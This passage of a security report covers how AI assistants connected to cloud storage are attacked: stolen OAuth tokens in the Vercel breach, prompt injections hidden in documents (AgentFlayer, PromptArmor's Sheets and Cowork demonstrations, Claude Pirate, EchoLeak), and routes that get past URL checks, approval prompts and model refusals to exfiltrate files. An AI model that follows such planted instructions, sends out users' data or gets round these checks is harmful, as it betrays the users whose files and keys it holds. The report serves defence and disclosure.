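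According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there entered one of Vercel's internal environments. The attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings that developers store alongside an application. These often include database passwords and keys to other services, so the stolen values could give access to systems outside Vercel.

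Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read it back, and Vercel said it had no evidence that the attacker read any of these variables. It first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a few more compromised accounts. Its checks with GitHub, Microsoft and others found no tampering with the software packages it publishes. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

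Vercel's fix for the flaw that exposed the variables is partial. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that Vercel was making "sensitive" the default for new variables, but Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* notes that users can still turn it off.

### What remains uncertain about the breach

Both companies say the attacker used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Workspace. Neither explains how a token for an office assistant led to control of the employee's whole account, or how the attacker moved from there into Vercel. Trend Micro suggests the attacker might have used single sign-on, credentials found in email or Drive, or another connected tool. According to CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, Vercel declined to answer questions and did not specify which internal systems the attacker accessed.

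The outside firm Hudson Rock reports in *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) that Lumma Stealer, a malicious program that collects saved passwords and login data, infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February. The employee had been searching for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock judged this infection the likely starting point because it was the only one at Context.ai in the firm's database and came about a month before the intrusion.

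The timing fits, but it does not prove that the attacker used those credentials. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin, but the 19 April statement does not mention the infection. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* said on 21 April that even the updated bulletin did not explain how the intruder first got in. Hudson Rock suggests that the stolen credentials helped the attacker get directly into Vercel's infrastructure, but Vercel says the attacker got in through an employee's Workspace account.

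Neither company says in its statement that the attacker took files from Google Drive. Trend Micro lists Drive documents among the data the account takeover exposed, but it infers this from the access such an account normally has. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security found that Context.ai's Chrome extension had a separate OAuth grant to read users' Drive files. OX Security believes the attack on Vercel began when the employee installed that extension. If so, the attacker may have been able to read Drive files, but that would not show that any were stolen. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* advises affected organisations to examine their Drive activity logs, which are the best place to check whether files were taken.

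Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters asked $2 million for what they said was Vercel's data. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* reports that the group denied involvement. The seller's list, which Trend Micro describes as unverified, included source code and internal communications, so it is also weak evidence about Drive.

### Salesloft Drift

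Attackers had used the same approach in August 2025 against Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams owned by Salesloft. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys.

Tokens for Drift's email integration also let the attackers read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts connected to Drift were exposed, and Google found no break-in at Workspace itself. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

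In The Hacker News, Blasco compared the Drift and Context.ai incidents. In both, attackers broke into a small vendor that held tokens for many organisations, then entered those organisations' systems with valid credentials. Neither theft required prompt injection, so a better-trained model would not have prevented either one.

### Who can approve a grant

Context.ai said that Vercel's settings appeared to have allowed the employee to grant such broad permissions. Forrester argues that a default-deny policy, which stops employees from connecting an application until an administrator allows it, would have prevented this. This is the most direct lesson from the incident, because the employee approved everything for a product that Vercel had not bought.

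Google Workspace administrators can trust, limit or block each outside application, and can choose what happens when an employee tries to connect one that nobody has reviewed. Microsoft lets administrators stop employees from approving applications and send the requests to a reviewer instead. In 2025 Microsoft changed its default policy so that users can no longer approve outside applications that ask to read their files and sites. An organisation with a custom policy should check that the policy includes the same restriction.

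The administrator should approve a plugin's specific scopes as well as the plugin itself. If a contract assistant has full Drive access, anyone who steals the vendor's tokens can reach the files of every connected employee. If a new version of the plugin requests wider scopes, the administrator should decide whether to approve them.

Many separate consent screens are hard to supervise. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets an organisation decide centrally which MCP servers its employees can use. The Model Context Protocol project now lists the extension as stable. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says the decision rests with the organisation's identity provider, the system employees already use to sign in at work. An outside company's server still needs its own token for the storage account, so administrators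 also have to control access grants at Google, Microsoft or Dropbox.

### Separate accounts for agents

An organisation can also give an agent its own storage account and share only the necessary folders with it. In the worked example, the agent's account could open 300 files, and even a token with full scope could reach only those. This helps when an application does not support a per-file scope. Staff can also suspend the agent's account without locking out an employee.

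If several people share the agent's account, they may be able to use it to get around normal permissions. A trainee might ask the agent about a salary file that only the finance director can open directly. The organisation can prevent this by giving each team its own agent account, or by checking the requesting person's permissions before every read. Someone also has to remove the account's access to folders that the task no longer needs, or the account will gradually accumulate access.

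A separate account loses its purpose if it can act as other users. Google's domain-wide delegation allows this by letting an administrator authorise a service account (an account for software) to access the data of users across the organisation. A storage agent that works in a few shared folders doesn't need domain-wide delegation.

### Short-lived tokens and safe storage

A short-lived access token limits how long a thief can use it, but software can copy many files in that time. At an assumed ten files a second, a thief could copy the example's 300 files in thirty seconds and 36,000 files in an hour. A short lifetime is more useful against a thief who finds the token later in an old log or backup.

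Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, but these help much less if a thief also has the refresh token. The document also requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which are applications that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop programs. Each use of a refresh token then produces a new one and retires the old one. If the thief and the real application both try to use the same token, the server can detect from the second attempt that someone has copied it.

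To get a new access token, an application that runs on its own server usually has to present a client secret (a password for the application itself) along with the refresh token. Where this is required, a thief who steals only the token database cannot get new access tokens. This protection fails if the secret is in the same place as the database, so the vendor should store them separately and limit which programs can read each.

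Encryption doesn't help if the intruder can use the system that decrypts the data. Vercel's chief executive said the company encrypted all customer variables in storage, but the attacker still obtained readable values. A reviewer should therefore ask a vendor whether it encrypts stored tokens and which employees and programs can decrypt them.

The model never needs a token, because the client adds it to each call. If the token were in the model's context, an attacker could inject an instruction to repeat it in a message or a web address. Developers should also keep tokens out of tool results, error messages and logs, since the model or a support employee may read these.

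The Model Context Protocol specifies that a plugin that runs on the user's own computer and communicates directly with the host program should take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings passed to it when it starts. An agent that can run commands on the same computer may be able to read those settings or the file they came from. The operating system's credential store is safer, provided that the agent's commands run under a different account or in an isolated environment that has no access to the store.

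Storing the token securely prevents an attacker from stealing it and using it without the agent, but it does not stop a poisoned file from steering the agent.

### Account-linking flaws in ChatGPT plugins

An attacker can also abuse the process that creates the connection. In March 2024 Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, published three flaws in how ChatGPT plugins linked accounts. One was that ChatGPT did not check that the same person started and finished installing a plugin, so an attacker could trick someone into installing a plugin with the attacker's credentials. The plugin could then pass that person's messages to the attacker.

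PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, also issued codes for users' accounts without properly checking who was asking. An attacker could have used one plugin built with it to reach a victim's private code on GitHub. Several other plugins did not verify the address to which they sent login credentials. The companies fixed the flaws after Salt reported them, and OpenAI retired that plugin system in 2024.

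### What the MCP authorization rules require

The protocol's current rules, dated 28 July 2026, address the weaknesses that Salt Labs found. An authorization server must send the code only to an address that exactly matches one registered in advance. The client should also attach a random value, called the state, to the request and reject any reply that does not contain it. This ties the reply to the person who began the process.

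Clients must use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client creates a secret and sends a scrambled version of it with the consent request. It reveals the original secret only when it exchanges the authorization code for a token, so someone who intercepts the code alone cannot use it. If the authorization server does not show that it supports PKCE, the client must refuse to continue.

The client must also name the server the token is for, and may not put the token in a web address, where logs and browser histories could record it. The July 2026 revision added a check on which authorization server sent the reply. This is meant to prevent a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server tricks the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. The check can miss an attack because the honest server is encouraged but not required to identify itself in the reply, and the client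 may proceed without that identification if the server never advertised that it would provide it. The new rules also forbid a client from reusing its registration credentials with a different authorization server, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

When an outside company runs a plugin between an assistant and a storage service, Google or Dropbox may skip the consent screen if the user has already approved the company. An attacker could register a different application with the company's server and send the user a link that uses the earlier approval. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires such a server to show its own consent page for each new application before it contacts the storage service. The page must name the application, list the scopes and show where the credentials will go.

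These protections apply only where a plugin follows the authorization rules in MCP. Authorization is optional under the protocol, and remote servers that support it are encouraged, but not strictly required, to follow those rules. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a plugin meets them just because its maker calls it an MCP server.

The rules are weaker on scopes than on codes and tokens. A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, and the client should ask for no more. But if the server doesn't specify them, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a careless developer may include every scope.

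Permissions can also build up after the first approval. When the assistant tries something its token does not allow, such as saving a file with a read-only token, the server can request the missing scope. The client then requests the old and new scopes together so that earlier functions keep working. Over several months, a token that at first only allowed reading one kind of file may also come to allow writing and sharing. Auditors should therefore check the current token's scopes, because the first consent screen may show far fewer.

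## Limiting which files and text the model reads

A model with a vetted plugin and a well-guarded token can still open a poisoned file. Limiting what the model reads can prevent this. If the model reads the file anyway, the same limits can stop it from opening confidential files.

### How a poisoned file reaches the model

Users often upload the harmful file themselves, for example when they ask an assistant to summarize a report or contract that someone else wrote. They can also bring harmful text into a spreadsheet by importing outside data. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists other everyday sources, including vendor templates, rows that software creates from incoming emails, and exports from customer databases where outsiders can type free text.

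An attacker can also put the file in the user's storage by sharing it. According to Lakera, a company that sells security software for AI, anyone can share a Google Doc with another user without triggering a notification. The document becomes searchable immediately, even if the recipient never opens it.

When a user asks for the latest project plan, the assistant chooses from whatever files match the search, which may include a poisoned one. OpenAI says that ChatGPT processes only the retrieved snippets of a connected file, so the attacker needs the poisoned passage to match the user's question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that malicious text could reliably come up as the most relevant result, even among many harmless documents.

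*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that one such file can affect every user whose search returns it. A filter that checks only what users type will miss the file.

### Why permission checks do not help

If an office manager can open both a supplier's contract and the payroll file, permission checks can't stop instructions planted in the contract from leading the agent to the payroll file. OpenAI limits ChatGPT to content available to the connected account. This keeps a colleague's private files from the manager, but a supplier could still use planted instructions to target files the manager can open.

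*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes a similar attack by email. Bob sends Alice a message with a hidden prompt, and Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her files and finds a confidential revenue figure that she is allowed to see but Bob is not. It puts the figure in the draft, which then goes to Bob.

The paper's remedy is to check the permissions of everyone involved, including Bob. This works when the system knows who will receive the text, but it is much less useful when the data leaves in a web request to an unknown server, as in the best-known attack on a cloud-storage plugin.

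### AgentFlayer

In August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Zenity (2025) lists ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google Gemini and Salesforce Einstein among the targets. The cloud-storage attack used Connectors, then a new feature that linked ChatGPT to Google Drive, SharePoint and other services.

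Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack designed to steal API keys, which are passwords that programs use to log in to other services, from a victim's Google Drive. The poisoned document looked like a company's policy on meetings but also contained about 300 words in tiny white type. A person would probably not notice them, but ChatGPT read them like any other text.

The hidden text began with imitation end-of-document markings, so that ChatGPT might treat the rest as a message from the user. Next came instructions to ignore the request for a summary and search the connected Drive for keys. Zenity Labs added a story about a developer with a deadline to make the search seem reasonable, because ChatGPT tends to avoid handling sensitive data. The last instructions were to put the keys into the web address of an image and not to mention the change of task.

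ChatGPT would load the image automatically, and whoever controlled the server could read the keys in the server's logs. The 2024 plugin attack that copied a user's chat history also relied on ChatGPT loading an image automatically.

The researchers' first attempt failed because OpenAI already checked image addresses before loading them, and the check rejected their server. They then moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service for developers, which the check accepted, and ChatGPT loaded it. Anyone, including an attacker, can rent space there and log every request for their stored files, along with any data attached to the address.

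In that version the user uploaded the document. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account of another version, in which the attacker shared the document to the victim's Drive. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting, it searched for keys instead. Zenity calls this a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim only has to use the product normally. In these two versions, that meant uploading a file or asking a question, neither of which would have seemed risky.

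AgentFlayer was a demonstration with invented files. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* notes that it could take only small amounts of data, not whole documents. This limit does little to protect keys, because they are short.

### What OpenAI fixed

Zenity reported the attack earlier in 2025 to OpenAI, which blocked it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates the stronger address checks to around August 2025 and says they stopped the attacks shown at Black Hat. Embrace The Red had reported the underlying image problem to OpenAI in early 2023.

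OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the current rule, under which ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. An address with a stolen key attached would normally be new, so ChatGPT would look for a different site or show the user a warning. This is a stronger protection than trusting every address on a host, which allowed the Azure address to load.

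Small leaks are still possible, according to Embrace The Red. Attackers have had other routes, including one that OpenAI has since patched, reported in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026).

All these fixes stop data from leaving, but ChatGPT can still read a poisoned file and act on it. In its description of Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits outbound requests, OpenAI warns that an injection in an uploaded file "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI also says in its current guidance for administrators that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk of prompt injection.

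Google had nothing to fix in Drive, which had correctly served files to an account that was allowed to open them. TechSpot reports that Andy Wen, a security director at Google Workspace, said the weakness was not specific to Google's platform. Zenity says several other vendors declined to change their products because they regarded the behaviour as intended.

### One sheet that led to twelve workbooks

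In 2026 OpenAI released an add-on that puts ChatGPT in a sidebar in Google Sheets. People downloaded it more than 185,000 times in less than a month. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes an attack on a user who is building a confidential financial model.

The user imports an external data set that contains an injection in white text, and asks ChatGPT to work the data into the financial model. ChatGPT follows the injection and runs the attacker's script, which has the permissions that the user granted to the add-on. The script sends the financial model to the attacker's server, finds a link to a budget spreadsheet in the stolen data, opens that workbook and looks for more links. In PromptArmor's test, the script stole twelve workbooks in total.

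The user had turned off automatic edits, so ChatGPT should have asked for approval, but the script ran anyway. Pressing the stop button did not halt a script that had already started.

ChatGPT needed to read only one poisoned sheet. The script collected the other workbooks, so limiting which files the model could read would not have protected them unless the limit also applied to the script.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and followed up twice, but received only an automated reply. It published its account on 27 May, with no mention of a fix. Administrators can control access to the add-on in ChatGPT's workspace settings, and a company that handles sensitive spreadsheets should keep it off until OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the flaw.

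### A shared document that ran code

Lakera used a Google Doc to take control of a developer's computer. The developer used Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI agent, and had connected it to Google Docs through a plugin. Lakera silently shared documents that had dull titles, such as "Meeting Notes", with the developer. When the developer asked Cursor to fetch the latest technical requirements, it found one of these documents instead.

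The document contained instructions for Cursor to download a script from a public website and run it. Cursor normally requires approval before running a command, but this developer had allowed it to run Python, a common programming language, without approval. The script collected passwords and keys for cloud services and code repositories, as well as the plugin's Google credentials. It also gave the attacker lasting access to the computer.

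Lakera says there is no bug to patch, because every part worked as its maker intended. But the attack depended on the developer letting Python run without approval, which Lakera says people do because they get tired of approving every command. Removing Python from the list of pre-approved commands would bring back the approval request, though a tired developer could still approve the script.

### What each measure would have stopped

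In the following table, software outside the model enforces each limit. An instruction to stay in one folder is only text in the model's context, and injected text can contradict it.

| Measure | AgentFlayer | ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Lakera's shared document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent read only files the user picks | Yes, unless the user also picked the file with the keys | Only if the limit also covers scripts | Yes, unless the developer picked the attacker's document |
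| Exclude files from outside the organisation | The shared version, but not the uploaded one | No, if the user copies the data in | Yes, if the attacker is an outsider |
| Open one folder or client per session | Yes, if the keys are elsewhere | Partly, if the limit also covers scripts | Yes, if the document is outside the folder |
| Remove hidden text | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since Lakera does not say that the text was hidden |
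| Scan for injections | Probably, as demonstrated | Possibly | Possibly, but the attacker could adapt the text |
| Keep passwords and keys out of documents | Yes | No, because the workbooks were themselves confidential | No, because the script took keys from the computer |
| Correct over-shared folders | No, if the keys are in the user's own files | Only for workbooks the user did not need | No |

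### Letting the user pick the files

In August 2026, OpenAI began letting paying users on the web add individual Google Drive files, or a whole folder, to a chat (KNTS, *ChatGPT can now open and edit your Google Drive files*). Users can also paste a link and ask ChatGPT to read that file, which OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* suggests doing when a search doesn't work.

Both methods tell ChatGPT where to look, but the connection still covers everything the account can open. A hidden instruction in the chosen file could therefore make ChatGPT search other files too. To prevent this, the company needs a token that covers only the chosen files, such as one with Google's per-file scope, or an administrator has to disable the search action where the app allows it.

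The cost is losing search, which is one of the main reasons to connect a drive at all.

The user may also pick a poisoned file. ChatGPT's file list includes documents that other people have shared directly with the user, so an attacker's file named "Technical Requirements" could appear near the real one. A narrow token would at least limit the damage to the other chosen files. Selecting a whole folder weakens this protection, because one poisoned file can then affect everything else in it.

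### Excluding files from outside the organisation

A Google Workspace administrator can turn off external sharing or limit it to certain domains. Nira's *How To Set Link Sharing Permissions In Google Workspace* describes another option that stops employees from receiving, opening or editing any files from outside, which would be impractical for a company that exchanges documents with suppliers every day. Lakera recommends accepting files only from trusted domains, which disrupts work less but leaves the company exposed if an attacker takes over a supplier's account.

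None of these settings would catch a poisoned attachment that an employee saves from an email and uploads. They also don't protect against insiders. Zenity Labs warns that a malicious employee could add hidden text to every document they can edit.

Another option is to let people receive outside files but stop the assistant from reading them. Google says administrators cannot control sharing for individual folders in a user's My Drive, and suggests putting files for external sharing in a separate shared drive. In ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces with the necessary controls, an administrator can then block the assistant from both that shared drive and My Drive. The SharePoint controls apply to whole groups of sites.

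These controls can't exclude a single folder or file in Google Drive, so the company may have to reorganise its files first. It should then share a harmless test file from an outside account and check whether ChatGPT can find it. The main drawback is that the assistant can no longer summarise a supplier's contract from storage. An employee who needs a summary can upload the contract to a separate session with no storage connected.

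### Opening one client's files per session

Suppose an accounting firm has 40 clients with 3,000 files each. If its agent can search the whole drive, a poisoned invoice from one client could expose all 120,000 files. Limiting each session to one client would reduce that to at most 3,000, all belonging to the client whose folder contained the invoice.

ChatGPT's Drive controls don't limit each session to one client's folder, because administrators set them for the whole workspace. The firm could create a separate storage account for each client's agent, or build a plugin that fixes the folder when the session starts and rejects requests for anything else. Staff could then no longer ask questions across clients, such as which contracts expire this month. The firm could answer those questions from a list of dates that contains no text from outsiders.

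An assistant with memory can carry text from one session to another. Zenity says an injected email could plant malicious memories in ChatGPT that affect every later session. A firm that separates the files an assistant reads therefore also has to separate its memory or turn it off.

An employee can also undo the separation by having the model read an outside document and then open confidential files in the same conversation, because text hidden in the document may still be in the model's context. The employee should start a new session before opening the confidential files.

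### Removing hidden text

AgentFlayer and the Sheets attack both relied on text that people could not see. Software that prepares files for the model can drop text that is tiny or matches the background, which would have removed both injections as the researchers wrote them. It can also leave out hidden columns and comments.

Some hidden content is useful, though. A spreadsheet may keep its assumptions in a hidden column, and a comment on a contract may explain why a clause changed. Removing these can make the model's answer wrong without the user knowing why. The software should report what it removed so the user can restore anything the task needs.

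If hidden text is exposed or removed, an attacker can write the injection in ordinary type instead. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes visible from hidden injections and notes that exposing hidden text doesn't ensure that users will understand or reject it. Few people would read a sixty-page contract before asking for a summary, and an instruction in the middle could look like part of the supplier's terms.

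### Scanning for injections

A scanner examines each file before the model reads it and blocks or flags text that resembles an injection. AgentFlayer's document would have been fairly easy to detect because it addressed ChatGPT by name and imitated system markings. Lakera recommends screening everything that passes between the plugin and the model, and sells a product that does so. A scanner can check far more files than a person can, and it stops attackers who reuse published examples.

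Attackers who adapt their text are harder to catch. Lakera says that an attacker can refine an injection offline until it reliably works on Cursor, and someone with access to a scanner could likewise refine one until the scanner misses it. *The Devil is in the Context* describes splitting an injection across several files that the agent combines during the task. A scanner that checks one file at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

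Some systems attach a safety label to a suspicious document and still pass it to the model. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) describes an attack in which the document contains text that imitates these labels. The attack can work if the model receives the label and the document as one block of text. Withholding the file until someone has reviewed it is safer.

Scanners also block some harmless files. A company's security training document might quote an injection, and the scanner could stop an employee from searching that document. If the scanner runs on another company's servers, that company receives the contents of every file it checks. A scanner is still worth having for a drive that takes in many outside documents, but the company should assume some injections will get through and limit the agent's access accordingly.

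### Secrets and over-shared folders

AgentFlayer needed keys saved in an ordinary document. A password manager or a secrets vault (a service that stores keys for software) is a better place for them, and moving them there hardly reduces what the assistant can do. The company should also replace any key that was in a document, because copies may remain in old versions, emails and other people's downloads.

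This doesn't protect documents that are confidential in themselves, such as the financial model in the Sheets attack. In SharePoint, administrators can block ChatGPT from reading files with selected sensitivity labels, but the block doesn't cover unlabelled files. ChatGPT's Google Drive controls can't exclude files by label.

Over-sharing makes these problems worse. If someone shared a salary folder with the whole company, most employees may never have noticed, but an agent's search can find it in seconds. A poisoned file could cause any employee's agent to open it. Administrators should ask folder owners who still needs access, starting with folders that are open to everyone or contain personal or financial data.

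Reducing edit rights also helps, because a malicious insider can then add hidden text to fewer documents. Some people will lose access they occasionally need and have to ask for it back. Even with correct permissions, a finance director's agent may need to read both payroll files and invoices from outside the company, so the director should have it read them in separate sessions.

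## Closing the routes by which files leave

Some poisoned files will get through even when a company limits what its agent reads. An agent that has read both a poisoned file and a payroll file can leak the payroll file only if it has a route for sending data out. Software outside the model can close these routes, and it works the same way whatever the model has read. But the company has to find the routes first, and the agent's list of tools shows only some of them.

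### Listing the outbound routes

Files can leave by any route that carries the model's output to a computer an outsider can read. An email tool is an obvious route. Others are side effects of displaying or storing the output, such as the automatic image loading that AgentFlayer exploited to steal keys from Google Drive.

A reviewer can find most routes by checking where each tool sends its inputs, where the user reads the agent's replies, where any code runs, and which programs later open the files and messages the agent creates.

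| Outbound route | What sends the data | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Images in replies | The browser or app that displays the reply | Whether it loads images from outside addresses |
| Links in replies | The user's browser, after a click | Whether the model can write links to any site |
| Web requests | The assistant's page-reading tool | Which addresses it can open, and who chose them |
| Code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) | Any program the model writes and runs | Which connections actually succeed |
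| Messages | The email or chat tool | Which recipients need no approval |
| File-upload interfaces | A tool or program that uploads files | Whose account receives the file |
| Shared links | The storage service | Whether the link works without a login |
| Helper services | A search engine, preview generator or file converter | Whether it opens addresses that the model wrote |

Helper services are easy to miss because the agent never contacts the attacker directly. The agent gives an address to a trusted service, which makes the request. For example, many chat applications open links in messages to show a preview of the page.

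Data can also leave the company through messages to the agent's own user, because an image in a message can contact an outside server when the user opens the message. Data can even leave after the conversation has ended, if background software processes a file that the agent saved.

Vendors' documentation is a useful starting point, but the reviewer should test its claims. Researchers found exceptions to two claims in Microsoft's documentation: that the code sandbox in its Copilot assistant had no network access, and that its Copilot Cowork agent asked for permission before sending messages.

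### Why a list of permitted domains can fail

Companies often restrict a code sandbox with a domain allowlist, so the sandbox can contact only the internet domains on the list. If a prompt injection makes the agent try to send a file to the attacker's own server, the connection fails.

Checking only the domain of an upload doesn't stop a program from sending files to an attacker's account on a permitted storage service. One domain may serve millions of customers, and the credential in the request determines whose account receives the file. The attacker only has to open an account with the service and include that account's key in the injected instructions.

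Narrowing the allowlist to one page or function of a service doesn't help if every customer uploads through that same page or function. Reviewers should therefore check, for each permitted domain, whether a stranger could open an account and receive files there. If so, files can leave through that domain.

### Anthropic's Files interface

In 2025 Anthropic let programs in Claude's code sandbox make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", was supposed to let Claude download software packages from services such as npm and GitHub. Its list of permitted domains also included Anthropic's own API, which has a Files API that lets customers upload files for Claude to use.

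Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, described in October 2025 how an attacker could use this to steal data. In his demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a document from the attacker. Instructions in the document made Claude copy the user's last conversation into a file and upload it through the Files interface. The instructions also supplied the attacker's API key, so the file went to the attacker's Anthropic account instead of the user's. The attacker could then open the file or ask Claude questions about it.

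The interface accepted up to 30 MB at a time, and an attacker could upload several files. 30 MB is about 10,000 pages of plain text at 3,000 characters a page. AgentFlayer, by comparison, could take only as much data as fitted into a web address.

Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts, especially when the instructions contained a readable key. He eventually got past this by mixing harmless code into the request. The refusals slowed him down, but the network settings would have allowed the upload at any time.

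Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its vulnerability programme. He objected that it was a security vulnerability because the default network settings were at fault. On 30 October Anthropic agreed that such reports were in scope and said it had closed this one by mistake.

Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending out data, including data from connected Google services. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Watching is weak protection because an upload may take only a few seconds. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* said the outlet had asked Anthropic whether it planned a mitigation, but included no reply.

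### The same route in Claude Cowork

The route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could use the route to steal a user's documents.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a Word document that looked like a skill for analysing real estate but contained an injection in tiny white text. When the user asked for an analysis, Cowork followed the injection and uploaded the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account without ever asking for approval. The file, a loan estimate, contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

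PromptArmor ran this attack against Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test scenario with Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor described as more resistant to injections, a developer uploaded a malicious guide to integrating an AI tool, and Cowork sent customer records to the attacker through the same interface. PromptArmor did not say how often either attack failed, so its tests don't show how much safer Opus 4.5 was.

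The property files were in a folder on the user's computer, and the attack did not use a storage plugin. But an agent that can read files through a plugin and also run code could send them to the same upload interface. PromptArmor called plugins a major risk because they give the agent both confidential and untrusted material.

PromptArmor said at the time that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed it. Anthropic had advised Cowork users not to give the agent access to sensitive local files. A company that uses either product should ask Anthropic whether the sandbox now rejects other customers' keys, and keep network access off until it gets an answer.

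### Copilot Cowork and links that need no login

Some storage services can issue pre-authenticated links, which let anyone who opens them download a file without logging in. One program can use such a link to pass a file to another without sharing an OAuth token. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's email, Teams chats and stored files, can obtain these links for files in OneDrive and SharePoint.

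In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could collect these links. The user had installed a skill that contained an injection. When the user asked Cowork to review the week's work, it loaded the skill, which described a supposed service for creating document previews for the summary. Cowork obtained a pre-authenticated link for each file and sent the user a Teams message with images whose addresses pointed to the attacker's server and included the links. When the user opened Teams, it requested the images, and the attacker received the links and could download the files.

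Cowork is supposed to ask for approval before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. The approval rule depended only on who would receive the message, and did not take into account which servers the message would contact when someone opened it. The exception seems reasonable otherwise, since people don't usually need protection from messages to themselves.

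The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The injection was five lines of an 81-line skill. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose automatically between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then repeated the attack with Opus 4.7 alone. Opus 4.7 leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly for the week's documents. Five trials are too few for a precise success rate, but they show that the attack did not depend on luck or on an old model.

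The user had little chance of noticing, because Cowork's record of the agent's work did not show the contents of the malicious message, even when the user clicked on the action. Cowork can also run scheduled tasks with nobody present, and a weekly review is the sort of task people would schedule.

PromptArmor attributed the leak to Microsoft's design of the product rather than to a specific bug, and did not report a fix. Administrators should therefore assume the route is open until a test in their company's own Teams and Outlook shows otherwise.

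### Why a leaked link is worse than leaked text

An attacker can get a file of any size through a link of a few hundred characters. Suppose an agent finds twenty contracts of 5 MB each. Leaking their contents in web addresses of 2,000 characters would take about 50,000 requests. Links to all twenty, at 500 characters each, would total 10,000 characters, which could fit into a single message.

A model can leak a file by passing on a link to it, without reading the file itself. This works even for scans, databases or long spreadsheets that the model could not have copied accurately, and the attacker gets the original, including any hidden columns and comments. A filter that checks outgoing text for bank details or Social Security numbers won't catch the leak, because the link contains neither.

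Administrators may also miss the leak when they check for over-shared files. A pre-authenticated link doesn't change who the file is shared with, so the leak won't show up in a report of externally shared files. These links normally expire, but an attacker's server can download the file as soon as it receives the link.

### Four sets of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and can draw on everything the user can open in the company's Microsoft account. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get this data out. The table includes one flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which can also connect to cloud storage.

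| Flaw and date of disclosure | Product | Clicks needed | Data within reach | Repair status | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | None | Anything in Copilot's context, including email, Teams chats and files from OneDrive and SharePoint | Fixed by June 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | One | Email, calendar, OneDrive and SharePoint | Fixed by June 2026 | None |
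| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | One | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive, plus Copilot's chat history and memory | Fixed on 18 August 2026 | None |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | None | Confidential data that Copilot could retrieve with the user's permissions | Fixed on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | None |

#### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot began with an email from outside the recipient's company, which the recipient did not have to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how his team at Aim Labs got past several of Microsoft's defences.

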